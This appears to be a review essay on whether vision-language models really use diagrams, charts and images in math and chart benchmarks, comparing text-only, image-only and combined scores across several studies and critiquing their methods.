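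The text-dominant row below follows that wording closely. The other rows are an illustration that applies the benchmark's rules to it.

| Version | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|
| Text-dominant | In triangle ABC, A = 80° and B = 60°. D is on AB, E is on AC, and DE is parallel to BC. Find angle CED. | Diagram |
| Text-lite | A = 80°, B = 60°, and DE is parallel to BC. Find angle CED. | Diagram |
| Vision-intensive | A = 80° and B = 60°. Find angle CED. | Diagram |
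| Vision-dominant | DE is parallel to BC. Find angle CED. | Diagram with "80°" and "60°" written in |
| Vision-only | Only a general instruction to answer the question in the image | The same diagram, with the remaining text drawn next to it |
| Text-only | Same as text-dominant | None |

The vision-intensive and vision-dominant versions both start from text-lite. One drops the implicit property, and the other moves the numbers into the diagram.

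### What each change costs

Zhang and colleagues tested models on 788 of the problems and asked ten college students to solve them too.

| Accuracy (%) | Text-dominant | Text-lite | Vision-intensive | Vision-dominant | Vision-only | Text-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.2 | 70.9 | 61.4 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 41.7 |
| GPT-4V | 54.7 | 41.4 | 34.9 | 34.4 | 31.6 | 48.7 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 30.7 | 26.1 | 24.1 | 24.1 | 21.4 | 28.9 |
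| Gemini-Pro | 26.3 | 23.5 | 23.0 | 22.3 | 22.2 | 27.3 |

(The text of the paper gives GPT-4V's text-only score as 41.1%, so one of the two figures is wrong.)

Each change between versions isolates one thing that the model has to get from the image:

| Change | What the model must now do | Loss, GPT-4V | Loss, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-dominant to text-lite | See the layout that the words described | 13.3 | 0.3 |
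| Text-lite to vision-intensive | Notice properties such as parallel lines | 6.5 | 9.5 |
| Text-lite to vision-dominant | Read the numbers and match them to angles and sides | 7.0 | 2.6 |
| Vision-dominant to vision-only | Read the question itself from the image | 2.8 | 1.6 |

GPT-4V's score drops most after the first change, which removes only descriptions of what the diagram already shows. People's scores barely drop, which suggests that the descriptions were redundant. The human figures are rough, though, because each of the ten students worked on only one of the six versions. A difference between two columns may just be a difference between two or three people.

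GPT-4V did get some information from the diagram. GPT-4, a related text-only model, answered the same questions without the diagram and scored 46.5% with the descriptions and 20.7% without them, a loss of 25.8 points. GPT-4V, which also had the diagram, lost about half as much when the descriptions were removed. If the two models are otherwise similar, the diagram made up for roughly half of what the descriptions had provided.

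### Newer models by version

Two papers from 2026 report MathVerse scores for each version. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Guided Verifier*, tested the first three models below, and Lau and colleagues tested the two Qwen models.

| Accuracy (%) | Text-dominant | Text-lite | Vision-intensive | Vision-dominant | Vision-only | Text-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.94 | 56.98 | 50.38 | 52.54 | 18.53 | 65.99 |
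| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.23 | 55.33 | 50.76 | 50.76 | 31.73 | 56.98 |
| GPT-4o | 61.17 | 52.92 | 46.45 | 46.95 | 36.93 | 54.70 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.5 | 58.8 | 54.8 | 55.6 | 36.9 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53.7 | 43.5 | 40.6 | 40.1 | 41.6 | not reported |

Nearly all of these scores are higher than GPT-4V's. The exceptions are Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is 1 point behind on the text-dominant version, and Claude Sonnet 4, which does much worse on the vision-only version. The pattern of losses is similar to GPT-4V's, though. Removing the redundant description lowers their scores by 8 to 14 points, while moving the numbers into the diagram lowers them by only 3 to 6. This is a little surprising, since matching "80°" to the correct angle seems harder than seeing that a point lies on a side of a triangle.

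In the vision-only column, where the question is part of the image, Claude Sonnet 4 loses 34 points, Gemini 2.5 Pro loses 19 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B gains 1.5. The diagram and its labels are the same in both versions, so these losses can't come from the geometry. As with other rendered questions, the prompt and the scoring can matter more than the image. Claude's 18.53% is hard to believe, because it is not far above the 12.4% that Zhang and colleagues give for random guessing, and Claude solves more than half of the problems when the question is typed.

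Other reports put vision-only scores far higher. LLM Reference's *MathVerse* leaderboard lists 89.7% for Seed2.1-Pro, which ByteDance measured for its own model, well above the students' 66.7%. Wizwand's *multimodal mathematical reasoning* leaderboard gives Gemini 2.5 Pro 81.2% on "MathVerse-V". If that label means the vision-only version, two set-ups produced scores about 50 points apart for the same model. Low vision-only scores therefore don't reliably show what current models can read. But a high score doesn't show that the gap between vision-only and text-dominant results has closed unless the same team also reports the text-dominant score.

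### Do models do better without the diagram?

MathVerse is best known for its claim that some models score over 5 points higher without the diagram. Zhang and colleagues report gains of 5.1 points for Qwen-VL-Max and 5.6 for InternLM-XComposer2. They conclude that these models read the diagram poorly, which interferes with their use of the text.

Those gains are not gains in accuracy. They come from a score that also gives credit for intermediate steps:

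score = 0.7 × (share of steps that are right) + 0.3 × (1 if the final answer is right, otherwise 0).

GPT-4 picks out the main steps of a solution, and GPT-4V marks each one. A solution with 80% of its steps right and a wrong final answer gets a step score of 0.56. On final answers alone, Qwen-VL-Max falls from 30.7% to 28.9% without the diagram, and InternLM-XComposer2 falls from 22.3% to 16.5%. Perhaps the step score rises without the diagram because the model makes fewer statements about the diagram, and so fewer false ones. Gemini-Pro improves on both measures without the diagram, but its accuracy rises by 1 point, or about eight problems.

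In the newer results, the diagram nearly always helps. Sun and colleagues report scores with and without it for 15 models, and only Qwen2.5-VL-32B did better without it, by 0.9 points. When the text is complete, the diagram raises the scores of Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o by a modest 5 to 8 points, while the students gained almost 30.

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) found a larger reversal with *MathSight*, a set of 661 university-level problems with figures. Qwen3-VL-235B solved 40.85% of the problems with the original figures and 50.53% with no figures. Its score without figures was also higher than GPT-5's score with them (45.39%). Wang and colleagues infer that Qwen3-VL-235B treats figures as noise.

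There are good reasons not to rely on this result. The no-figure test included only Qwen models, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 61.72% in it, compared with 33.74% when it had the figures. That would make a 3-billion-parameter model the best in the study, 16 points ahead of GPT-5. A text-only Qwen3 model, which according to the paper has the same backbone as Qwen3-VL, scored only about 24% on the same text. Differences this strange suggest a fault in the prompts or the scoring. Also, 82% of the problems are calculus, so the results are weak evidence about geometry.

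MathSight also tested models on hand-drawn copies of every figure, made by graduate students, and on photographs of the printed figures. For 82% of the problems, GPT-5 was right on all three versions (original, redrawn and photographed) or wrong on all three. A model that read the figures perfectly would be just as consistent, because all three versions contain the same facts. The result therefore doesn't support Wang and colleagues' interpretation that models don't really see the figures. To find out whether a model uses a figure, an experimenter has to change what the figure shows.

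### Training on the wrong pictures

Liu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Visual Modality in Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning*, did this for training data. They took four published collections of illustrated mathematics problems and trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model on each, in three stages. The first stage trained the connection between the vision encoder and the backbone, the second used general questions about images, and the third used the mathematics problems. They made three versions of the third stage, one with the right images, one with the images shuffled so that each problem got the wrong one, and one with no images.

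| Mean score on five mathematics benchmarks | Right images | Shuffled images | No images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiMath | 40.1 | 37.2 | 36.4 |
| MAVIS | 37.1 | 34.7 | 34.2 |
| MathLLaVA | 36.1 | 32.5 | 32.7 |
| G-LLaVA | 35.2 | 34.6 | 35.4 |

Training on the wrong diagrams lowered scores by less than 4 points on average. On MathVerse alone, the drop was between 2.3 and 5.5 points. Two of the models improved on GeoQA, a set of multiple-choice geometry questions. Evidently the mathematics training mostly taught the models how to work through written problems.

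The finished models may still use diagrams, because all of them had already learned to use images in the first two training stages, when the images were still matched to the right text. Liu and colleagues compare their result with LLaVA-1.5, a general model whose score on everyday picture questions fell from 79.2 to 46.2 after training on shuffled images. But LLaVA-1.5 has only two training stages, so the shuffling presumably disrupted the stage in which it first learned to answer questions about images. A fairer comparison would have added a third stage of everyday picture questions and shuffled the images only in that stage.

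Their tests with and without images show that the benefit of diagrams depends on the benchmark. GPT-4o solved 57.7% of GeoQA from the text alone and 58.9% with the diagrams, so the diagrams add little to what the text already provides. On MathVerse, adding the images raised its score from 25.4% to 46.8%. That increase overstates the value of the diagrams, because a fifth of the questions are vision-only, and without the image the model doesn't receive the question.

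GeoQA may have a further flaw. The MultiMath model answered 74.4% of GeoQA's questions correctly, but only 7.1% correctly both before and after Liu and colleagues reordered the answer options. If it had guessed at random among four options the second time, it would have been right both times on about 19%. Either the model had learned which letter to choose, or the scoring went wrong.

### Same question, different diagram

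Liu and colleagues built HC-M3D, a set of 1,851 geometry problems that can't be solved from the text alone. For 429 of the questions, they added a second diagram that looks much like the first but changes the answer. In one case they swapped the labels G and H, and in another they moved point A to a different place on a circle.

| Result on the 429 pairs (%) | GPT-4o | Qwen2-VL-72B | InternVL2-8B | MathLLaVA |
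|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all diagrams | 45.8 | 48.3 | 38.3 | 37.2 |
| Right on both diagrams | 19.1 | 20.3 | 16.6 | 8.4 |
| Same answer to both diagrams | 42.0 | 51.5 | 34.0 | 75.3 |

The correct answers within each pair differ, so a model that gives the same answer twice is wrong at least once. GPT-4o gave the same answer twice for 42% of the pairs, and MathLLaVA for three-quarters of them.

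We can also use the first two rows to calculate how often a model got exactly one diagram of a pair right. For GPT-4o this is 2 × (45.8 − 19.1), or about 53% of the pairs. If its main weakness were the mathematics, it would tend to fail on both diagrams, since they usually need similar reasoning. Some of these single correct answers must be lucky guesses among the options, and in some pairs the second diagram may need a harder argument. Still, the pattern fits a model that can produce a plausible answer to the question but often fails to detect that the diagram requires a different one.

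### Shapes, lengths and angles on their own

Some benchmarks test only whether models can read a diagram, without requiring them to solve a problem. *VisOnlyQA* (2024) includes questions about shapes, lengths and angles. Phi-3.5-vision, a small open model, got 17% of the length questions and 27% of the angle questions right. Models made errors even on figures with just two or three lines, so clutter can't be the only cause. The angle between two lines made little difference to how well models compared them, although the researchers had expected wider angles to make the comparison harder. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better.

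*GePBench* (2024) also tests the recognition of shapes and their spatial relations. GeoPerceive, from *Enhancing Geometric Perception in VLMs via Translator-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), generates each diagram from a short program that lists its points, lines and circles, so the program is an exact record of what a model should recognise. *GeoDANO* (2025) tests the vision encoder alone on points, lines and relations such as perpendicularity. This is useful because when the encoder fails to capture a fact, the backbone never receives it in a usable form.

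Better recognition doesn't automatically lead to better solutions. Liu and colleagues wrote 9,000 questions of the form "Is there a point X in the image?", half of them about points that weren't there. They scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of real points that the model finds. Always answering yes would score 66.7. G-LLaVA scored 73.7 with its usual encoder and 81.0 with three encoders side by side. But with three encoders, its accuracy on HC-M3D fell from 45.4% to 39.4%, and its MathVerse score also fell slightly. The model may have needed more training to use the extra visual tokens, or difficulty finding labelled points may not have been what limited its performance.

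### Geometry or drawing conventions?

A geometry teacher might object to the vision-intensive version of the triangle problem because it neither states that DE is parallel to BC nor includes the small arrows that textbooks use to mark parallel lines. Students learn not to assume that lines are parallel because they look parallel, and without that assumption the size of angle CED can't be determined. A solver who relies on how the drawing looks can still choose 140°, or rule out 40° and 60° because the angle looks obtuse. A model that doesn't rely on the drawing in this way gets the problem wrong, even though its reasoning is more rigorous.

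The students' results give this objection some weight, since their largest loss among the versions with a diagram was on this step and was even larger than GPT-4V's. There are similar complaints that the vision-dominant version tests whether a model knows which angle a nearby number belongs to, and that the vision-only version tests reading. Liu and colleagues also call MathVerse's division of information between text and diagram "somewhat ambiguous", because annotators have to decide case by case what counts as visible.

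The objection is much weaker for the step from text-dominant to text-lite. The numbers, the parallel lines and the question stay in the text, and the model only has to read facts such as D lying on AB from the diagram. This also relies on a convention, that a point drawn on a line is on the line, but nobody could use a diagram without accepting it. Every model in the two accuracy tables loses accuracy on this step, while people lose very little. HC-M3D avoids most of the problem because both diagrams in a pair follow the same conventions and have the same text.

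The loss on that step is also hard to explain with the verbal-bottleneck account, since "D is on AB" is easy to put into words. It is consistent with both the perception and access accounts. Zhang and colleagues favour perception, because most of GPT-4V's errors in their analysis came from misreading the diagram, and such errors became more common when the diagram held more of the information. But GPT-4V also classified these errors, and it misread function plots often enough that the team had to give it written descriptions of them. Its judgments about whether a diagram was misread are therefore not very reliable.

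## Do models answer chart questions better from the data table?

A chart and its data table should make a cleaner pair than a triangle and a paragraph, because software usually draws the chart from the table. Suppose two shops, Ash and Elm, sold these numbers of bicycles:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | 40 | 62 |
| Elm | 35 | 47 |

How many more did Ash sell than Elm in 2025? From the table, a model looks up 62 and 47 and subtracts to get 15. The bar chart has a black bar for Ash and a grey one for Elm in each year, and its axis has a label every 20 bicycles. The model has to match the colours to the legend, pick the right two bars, follow their tops across to the axis and estimate values that fall between the labels. If it reads 63 and 46, both estimates are within about 2% of the truth, but the answer is 17, which is 13% too high. (Many charts print the value above each bar, and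 then the model only has to read it.)

### True tables and extracted tables

*ChartQA* (2022) introduced a widely used set of questions about real bar, line and pie charts. A numerical answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the true value. The researchers trained four small models for the task and tested them with the true data table and with a table that chart-reading software had extracted from the image.

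| Accuracy on ChartQA (%) | True table | Extracted table | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaPas | 51.80 | 41.28 | 10.5 |
| T5 | 59.80 | 41.04 | 18.8 |
| VL-T5 | 59.12 | 41.56 | 17.6 |
| VisionTaPas | 61.84 | 45.52 | 16.3 |

VL-T5 and VisionTaPas also receive image features, while the other two get only the question and the table. The losses in accuracy therefore measure the effect of extraction errors, not the difference between working from a chart and from a table. Even with entirely correct numbers, the best model got more than a third of the questions wrong.

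In *DePlot*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) trained a better extractor and passed its tables, without the charts, to large language models. They compared the results with MatCha, a model that answers directly from the image.

| Accuracy (%) | ChartQA, written by people | ChartQA, generated | PlotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatCha, from the image | 38.2 | 90.2 | 91.5 |
| DePlot's table, GPT-3 | 36.5 | 37.3 | 41.6 |
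| DePlot's table, Flan-PaLM | 57.8 | 76.7 | 48.1 |
| DePlot's table, Flan-PaLM and Codex, vote over 20 answers | 67.6 | 91.0 | 66.6 |

Accuracy on the questions that people wrote rose from 38.2% to 67.6%, but the table doesn't account for all of the gain. DePlot has 282 million parameters and the same architecture as MatCha, while Flan-PaLM has 540 billion, so the comparison changes the format and also makes the reasoning model nearly 2,000 times larger. GPT-3, given the same tables, did slightly worse than MatCha. About 10 of the 29 points also come from voting over many answers and letting Codex write programs.

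On PlotQA, scores are 25 points higher from the image than from the table. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues give two reasons. First, PlotQA's questions follow a few templates, which MatCha had learned from thousands of examples (it beats the human score of 80.5%). Second, many questions ask about colours, shapes or directions, which DePlot's tables leave out.

### Scoring an extracted table

The older measure of extraction quality compares only the numbers. The error of an extracted number p against a true number t is

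D(p, t) = min(1, |p − t| / |t|).

The measure pairs the numbers so that the total error is as small as possible, divides that total by the number of entries in the longer list, and subtracts the result from 1. An extractor that swapped the names Ash and Elm would get a perfect score because its table would still contain all four numbers, but a model using that table would answer that Elm had sold more.

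Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues instead treat each entry as a row name, a column name and a value. They match entries by name and multiply the similarity of the names by the similarity of the values, so the swap loses credit. On 50 extracted tables, the new score correlated at 0.87 with human ratings, compared with 0.46 for the old one. DePlot scored 94.2% on PlotQA charts by the new measure, but 78% on ten charts from a website outside its training data.

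The two measures can rank models differently. In *Are Large Vision Language Models up to the Challenge of Chart Comprehension* (2024), GPT-4V scored higher than Gemini on the measure that includes names but lower on the one that compares only numbers. *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors* (2026) reports that advanced VLMs produce well-structured tables but often fill them with inaccurate values.

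In *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026), giving the model an extracted table along with the chart raises the system's ChartQA accuracy only slightly, from 80.35% to 82.70%. On ChartQAPro, a harder set of questions from 2025, the full system scores 40.70%, compared with 55.81% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 85.02% for people.

### The same claims, from a table or a chart

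Ho, Wu and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Format Matters*. They tested each of 12 open VLMs with the true table as text and with a chart of the same data, asking whether the data support or refute a claim such as "method A beats every baseline". They used two collections. SciTabAlign+ has 162 claims from published papers, whose tables they turned into four styles of chart. ChartMimic+ has 152 claims that annotators wrote for existing charts, with tables recovered from the plotting code. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "supported" and "refuted".

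| Macro-F1 | SciTabAlign+, table | SciTabAlign+, charts | ChartMimic+, table | ChartMimic+, chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0 | 58.3 | 83.3 | 87.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 86.3 | 68.5 | 92.1 | 90.1 |
| InternVL3-38B | 82.4 | 62.5 | 90.1 | 86.2 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 56.7 | 33.4 | 61.4 | 33.3 |

On each collection, 11 of the 12 models did better from the table. But the gap is usually much smaller on ChartMimic+, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B did better from the chart there. The difference between the collections may come from how the pairs were made. The SciTabAlign+ claims come from papers that presented the results as tables, so they may depend on comparisons that are easy in a table but awkward in an automatically drawn chart. The ChartMimic+ annotators had the chart in front of them and could reject unsuitable charts.

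The SciTabAlign+ charts seem to contain enough information. On 50 of the claims, one student scored 94.0 from the tables and another scored 96.0 from the charts. The test is small, but it makes it unlikely that a 20-point gap comes from details missing from the charts.

LLaVA-v1.6-34B has the largest gap on both collections, but its scores are weak evidence of how it handles charts. ChartMimic+ has equal numbers of supported and refuted claims, so a model that always gives the same answer gets a macro-F1 of exactly 33.3. Ho and colleagues also couldn't compute a correlation between this model's table and chart answers, as happens when one set of answers never varies.

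The size of the gap differed between two studies of the same model. *Encoded but Not Routed* (Kumar, Ho and colleagues, 2026) retested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on SciTabAlign+ with almost the same prompt as *Format Matters*, and the model scored 4.6 points lower on basic bar charts than on tables. The corresponding gap in *Format Matters* was 14.6 points, using the table score for the full set of 372 claims.

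### Code as text, and the length of the input

The code that draws a chart is another text version of it. In *Benchmarking Multi-Image Understanding in Vision and Language Models*, Zhao, Zong and colleagues (2024) introduced MIRB, a benchmark of questions that require several images. In one task, models get a plot and screenshots of several pieces of code, and must pick the piece that drew the plot. The researchers also supplied the code as text. On this task and two others that involve reading, models usually did better with text, sometimes much better.

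They caution that text often takes fewer tokens than a picture of the same text, so a model may do better simply because it has less input to keep track of. This applies to most image-text comparisons, and they could not separate this effect from text being easier to read. One way to try would be to pad the code with irrelevant lines until it took up as many tokens as the screenshots. They also describe the text condition as bypassing the vision encoder, which leaves it unclear how the models received the plot itself.

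### When the chart wins

Some questions depend on information that isn't in the table. In a sample of 300 human-written questions from *ChartQA*, 44% referred to a visual feature, most often colour or length. A model can still answer some of these from the table, since the tallest bar has the largest number. But if someone asks about "the grey bar" in the bicycle chart, the table doesn't show which shop is grey.

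In an example from Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, the question is whether the average of the bars for "identity theft" is greater than the highest grey bar. Flan-PaLM correctly calculated an average of 33 from the table, but the table didn't show which column was grey. The model used the light blue bars instead, whose highest value was 26, and its answer of "yes" was correct only by luck.

A chart can also help when the table contains all the data. In *Does visualization help AI understand data?*, Li, Sun and Wattenberg (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet sets of points as numbers, as a scatter plot, or as both, and asked for patterns and features of interest. When the points formed four or five clusters, GPT-4.1 was at least 2.3 times as likely to give the right number of clusters with the correct plot as without it, and Claude at least 1.7 times. Plots also helped both models find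 outliers and recognise curves that rise and then fall.

The researchers shuffled the points, which made the text version harder than necessary. A list sorted from left to right would show the values rising and then falling. They also counted an answer about a curve as correct only if it used a word such as "parabola" or "quadratic". Models given the numbers often wrote "nonlinear" or "curved", which are accurate descriptions but were marked wrong. The plot could also be misleading. When only three points lay beyond the peak, Claude described the trend as logarithmic, logistic or sigmoid in 91% of its responses to the correct plot, compared with 25% of its responses to the numbers.

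Still, a plot should plausibly help a model find clusters. A cluster spans many rows of a table, so a model working from the numbers has to compare many pairs of points to find one.

### FUGU: supplying the coordinates

In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) tried to find where chart reading goes wrong inside a model. Their benchmark, FUGU (Fundamentals of Graph Understanding), has 3,968 questions about 768 scatter plots. Each plot has 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 points at whole-number positions, and each point has its own combination of colour and shape, such as a red star. The five tasks are to count the points, give one point's position, find the distance between two points, find the point with the largest or smallest x or y, and find the average position.

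Of the three open models studied, InternVL3 14B answered 69.3% of the questions correctly, LLaVA-OneVision 7B 55.7% and LLaMA-3.2 11B 55%. All three always counted a single point correctly and never counted 16 points correctly.

The models often solved a question by first listing coordinates, so Tartaglini and colleagues checked those lists. LLaMA-3.2's accuracy fell from 91% on the simplest plots to 20% on the most crowded, while InternVL3's stayed nearly perfect. One list for an eight-point plot had three points wrong. It put both the blue square and the blue triangle at (1, 3), although the triangle was at (2, 1). A model using that list to find the point with the smallest x would have a tie between the two, when the correct answer is the blue square.

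Next, the researchers started the model's reply with a list of coordinates, either its own or the correct one, and left the plot in the prompt. Correct coordinates substantially improved the overall scores of LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision, while the models' own lists improved them much less or lowered them. Wrong coordinates therefore caused many of these two models' wrong answers. InternVL3 already read the points well, and its scores changed little.

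But correct coordinates did not help LLaMA-3.2 on distance. The researchers attribute this to arithmetic errors, since its answers were usually only one unit off. For points at (1, 2) and (7, 4), for example, it has to compute √(6² + 2²) = √40, or about 6.3. The prompt may also be partly responsible. When LLaMA-3.2 replied freely, it wrote out this formula step by step, but the printed template for the supplied coordinates includes an instruction to respond only with the answer, which would keep it from showing its working.

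Correct coordinates lowered accuracy on all four tasks that depend on the overall pattern. The tasks used 16 to 128 points and asked whether a correlation was above 0.5, which of two clusters a point belonged to, what type of function fitted the data, and which point was an outlier. The models never listed coordinates for these tasks unprompted. The same instruction to answer briefly may have contributed to the drop, but the result fits what Li, Sun and Wattenberg found with clusters and curves.

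### Where does the information get lost?

Tartaglini and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the models' internal vectors to test whether the vision encoder had captured the positions. Probes on the encoders identified the points' positions with 100% accuracy on test images. Accuracy was lower on the language backbones. It dropped sharply in LLaVA-OneVision, rose through LLaMA-3.2's layers without reaching the encoder's level, and stayed fairly high in InternVL3. For distances in LLaMA-3.2, the probes were perfect on the encoder but failed on the backbone. The researchers conclude that the main loss occurs when information passes from the vision encoder to the language backbone.

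They also used activation patching, which copies internal vectors from one run into another. They took two plots with a small difference, such as a point in a different place, and copied the encoder's vectors for the patches containing the points from one run into the other. If the answer changed to match the plot that supplied the vectors, those vectors had affected it. This always worked at the first layer, because copying the patches there amounts to copying that part of the image. At deeper layers it worked less often, and copying the whole layer worked better than copying either the point patches or all the others, because the information about a point had spread across the image's vectors.

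The patching shows that the answer depends on these vectors, but not where the information is lost. The evidence for where it is lost comes from the probes, and the two sets of probes had very different inputs. In LLaMA-3.2, the encoder probe received the vectors for all 1,601 patches side by side, about two million numbers arranged by position. To locate the red star, it only had to learn what a red star looks like at each position, and a probe on the raw pixels might do nearly as well. The backbone probe received only the vectors for the words of the prompt, and answering one question should not require storing every point's position there.

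Training on 100,000 examples covering all nine tasks improved all three models, bringing their average accuracy to between 77.7% and 85.9%. Tartaglini and colleagues see the remaining errors as a sign of fundamental limits in the architecture. InternVL3's results on the basic tasks make that doubtful, because training raised its counting score from 63.9% to 100% and its position score from 91.5% to 99.2%.

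Stronger models could already read these small plots without special training. GPT-5 scored 100% on position and 99.8% on distance, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 99.6% and 100%. But GPT-5 scored only 19.7% on the average position. Since it can add and read every point correctly, a problem with the prompt or the scoring seems more likely than a real inability to compute the average.

Kumar and colleagues reach a conclusion similar to FUGU's with bar and line charts. A probe using InternVL3-8B's internal vectors judged 82.7% of claims about basic bar charts correctly, while the model itself answered 56.2% correctly. This gap is weaker evidence for the access account than it looks, because the same kind of probe did worse on tables than on charts, even though the models answer better from tables. The probe's success is therefore a poor guide to what a model can use. The researchers also chose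 the best layer by its score on the test claims, and they describe their evidence as correlational.

In *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) attribute more of the errors to the encoder. They separate charts whose details the encoder fails to capture from those whose details the backbone fails to extract. Training on instructions improved extraction, but the encoder remained a critical bottleneck. This doesn't necessarily contradict FUGU, whose plots have at most 16 distinct shapes at whole-number positions. An encoder can preserve those shapes and positions and still lose the difference between a bar at 62 and a bar at 63.

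## Does adding the image help when the text already says everything?

In the FUGU chart experiment, the models received the points' coordinates as text along with the plot. Several benchmarks also test this combination, presenting each problem as text, as an image, and as both together.

A good solver should do at least as well with the image and text together as with the text alone, because it can ignore the image. The combined score should therefore be compared with the text-only score. Models usually score lower on the image alone, so a combined score that beats the image-only score may only mean that the model used the text.

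All three explanations predict that a model will score about the same with the picture and text together as with the text alone, or slightly lower if the extra input interferes. On the perception account, a badly read picture adds nothing, or adds wrong facts that conflict with the correct ones. On the verbal-bottleneck account, the text already supplies the words that the model would otherwise have to find for the picture. On the access account, the model reasons from the text and doesn't use the picture's content. A clear gain would be more informative, because the model would have to extract something from the picture and use it.

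SpatialEval, which Wang, Ming and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Is A Picture Worth A Thousand Words?*, is an early benchmark with this design. Its tasks cover maps, mazes, grids and real-world scenes. Mazes suit the design well because they convert easily between image and text. The survey *How Far are VLMs from Visual Spatial Intelligence?* (2025) explains that maze tests mark the start, exit, walls and open squares with different characters in the text version and different colours in the image. Wang and colleagues report that redundancy between picture and text can significantly improve performance. Results on later benchmarks have been less consistent.

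A useful control is to keep the full text and replace the picture with random noise or an unrelated picture. If the score changes as much as it does with the original picture, the cause is the presence of an image rather than what it shows.

### A number puzzle in three forms

*Do Vision-Language Models Truly Perform Vision Reasoning?* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CrossMath, a benchmark of puzzles in which equations cross like words in a crossword. Suppose a row reads 7 + □ = 12, and a column starting at that blank reads □ × 3 = □. Finding the shared blank, 5, takes one step, and finding the last blank, 15, takes two because it depends on the 5.

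The researchers took screenshots of puzzles from a website that generates them. To make the text version, they cut out the cells, had Qwen3-VL-Max read them, and put the contents into a table with the same rows and columns. People then checked all 250 test puzzles. The table preserves the layout as well as the numbers, so the two versions match more closely than a diagram and a paragraph would.

| Qwen3.5-Plus | Blanks filled correctly (%) | Whole puzzles correct (%) |
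|---|---|---|
| Text | 97.27 | 92.80 |
| Text and image | 85.22 | 74.80 |
| Image | 35.65 | 12.40 |

The model solved 45 fewer of the 250 puzzles when it was given the image along with the text, so the image had some effect. But the model must still have relied mostly on the text, since it solved only 31 puzzles from the image alone.

For a rough idea of how much it relied on each, suppose the model worked from the image alone on a share q of the puzzles and from the text alone on the rest. Its score on whole puzzles would be

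92.80(1 − q) + 12.40q = 74.80,

which gives q = 22%. The same calculation with the share of blanks gives 20%. The agreement is neat, but other explanations would fit too. Xu and colleagues mention that smaller models often reason in circles until they run out of room without giving an answer, and the example command in Xu and colleagues' published code limits each reply to 16,384 tokens. If the picture made replies longer, some of the 45 puzzles might have been lost that way. The noise control would help here.

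Qwen3.6-Plus did best with both versions, solving 79.60% of the puzzles, and its text score was comparable to those of the other top models. All the models the paper names in its results are from Alibaba's Qwen family. The finding that a redundant picture lowers scores on these puzzles is therefore based on one developer's models, although the paper describes it as one about state-of-the-art VLMs.

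Xu and colleagues argue that misreading is not the main reason for the poor image scores. One of their arguments is that accuracy falls as the number of steps grows. With images, Qwen3.5-27B gets 42.26% of the one-step blanks right but only 5.88% of those that take four or more. But misreading could cause this fall too. A one-step answer depends on two printed numbers, and every further step requires at least one more. If a model reads each number correctly with probability r and never makes a reasoning mistake, it gets a k-step answer right with a probability of at most about

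rᵏ⁺¹.

If r² is 0.4226, then r is 0.65 and r⁵ is 0.116, so accuracy would fall to about 12% at four steps even with no reasoning errors.

Their other evidence is stronger. Models made few errors when asked to copy the puzzle images into tables, so it seems unlikely that they misread a third of the numbers. As with rendered word problems, though, a model may read the image less accurately while solving than while copying. Removing the cell borders also lowered scores more than changing the font, colours or background did, so part of the difficulty may be working out where each cell is. Fine-tuning on puzzle images raised the image scores substantially. Later in the paper, Xu and colleagues themselves suggest that visual perception and its connection to text may be the main bottleneck.

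### When the picture helps

Tang and colleagues also ran the combined condition in SEAM. Of the 21 models, 10 scored higher overall with both versions than with text, and 11 scored lower. The averages hide some very different results:

| Accuracy (%) | Text | Image | Both | Change from text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, graphs | 79.1 | 68.4 | 99.9 | +20.8 |
| Llama 3.2 90B, chemistry | 50.1 | 36.3 | 55.1 | +5.0 |
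| Claude Sonnet 4, graphs | 97.4 | 41.4 | 97.1 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5, music | 80.6 | 34.3 | 76.4 | −4.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B, graphs | 58.1 | 33.9 | 41.4 | −16.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, graphs | 73.9 | 44.6 | 47.3 | −26.6 |

Given both the text and the image, GPT-5 answered 99.9% of the 800 graph questions correctly, missing about one. If its mistakes with text alone and with the image alone were independent, at least one of the two answers would be right on 1 − 0.209 × 0.316, or 93.4%, of the questions. Always choosing the better of the two answers would therefore still fall short of 99.9%. Either the mistakes hardly overlapped, or the model combined facts from the two versions.

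But GPT-5's text score is oddly low, perhaps because it did badly on just one of the four graph tasks. If it solved the other three perfectly, its score on that one would be about 16%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing and would suggest that it had misunderstood the question. For example, it might have numbered the rows of the matrix from 1 instead of 0, and the labels in the drawing would have shown the correct numbering. The model would then have used the picture only for the numbering and still taken the edges from the matrix. Scores for each task would show whether this is right. Without graphs, GPT-5's overall gain of 5.3 points would almost disappear.

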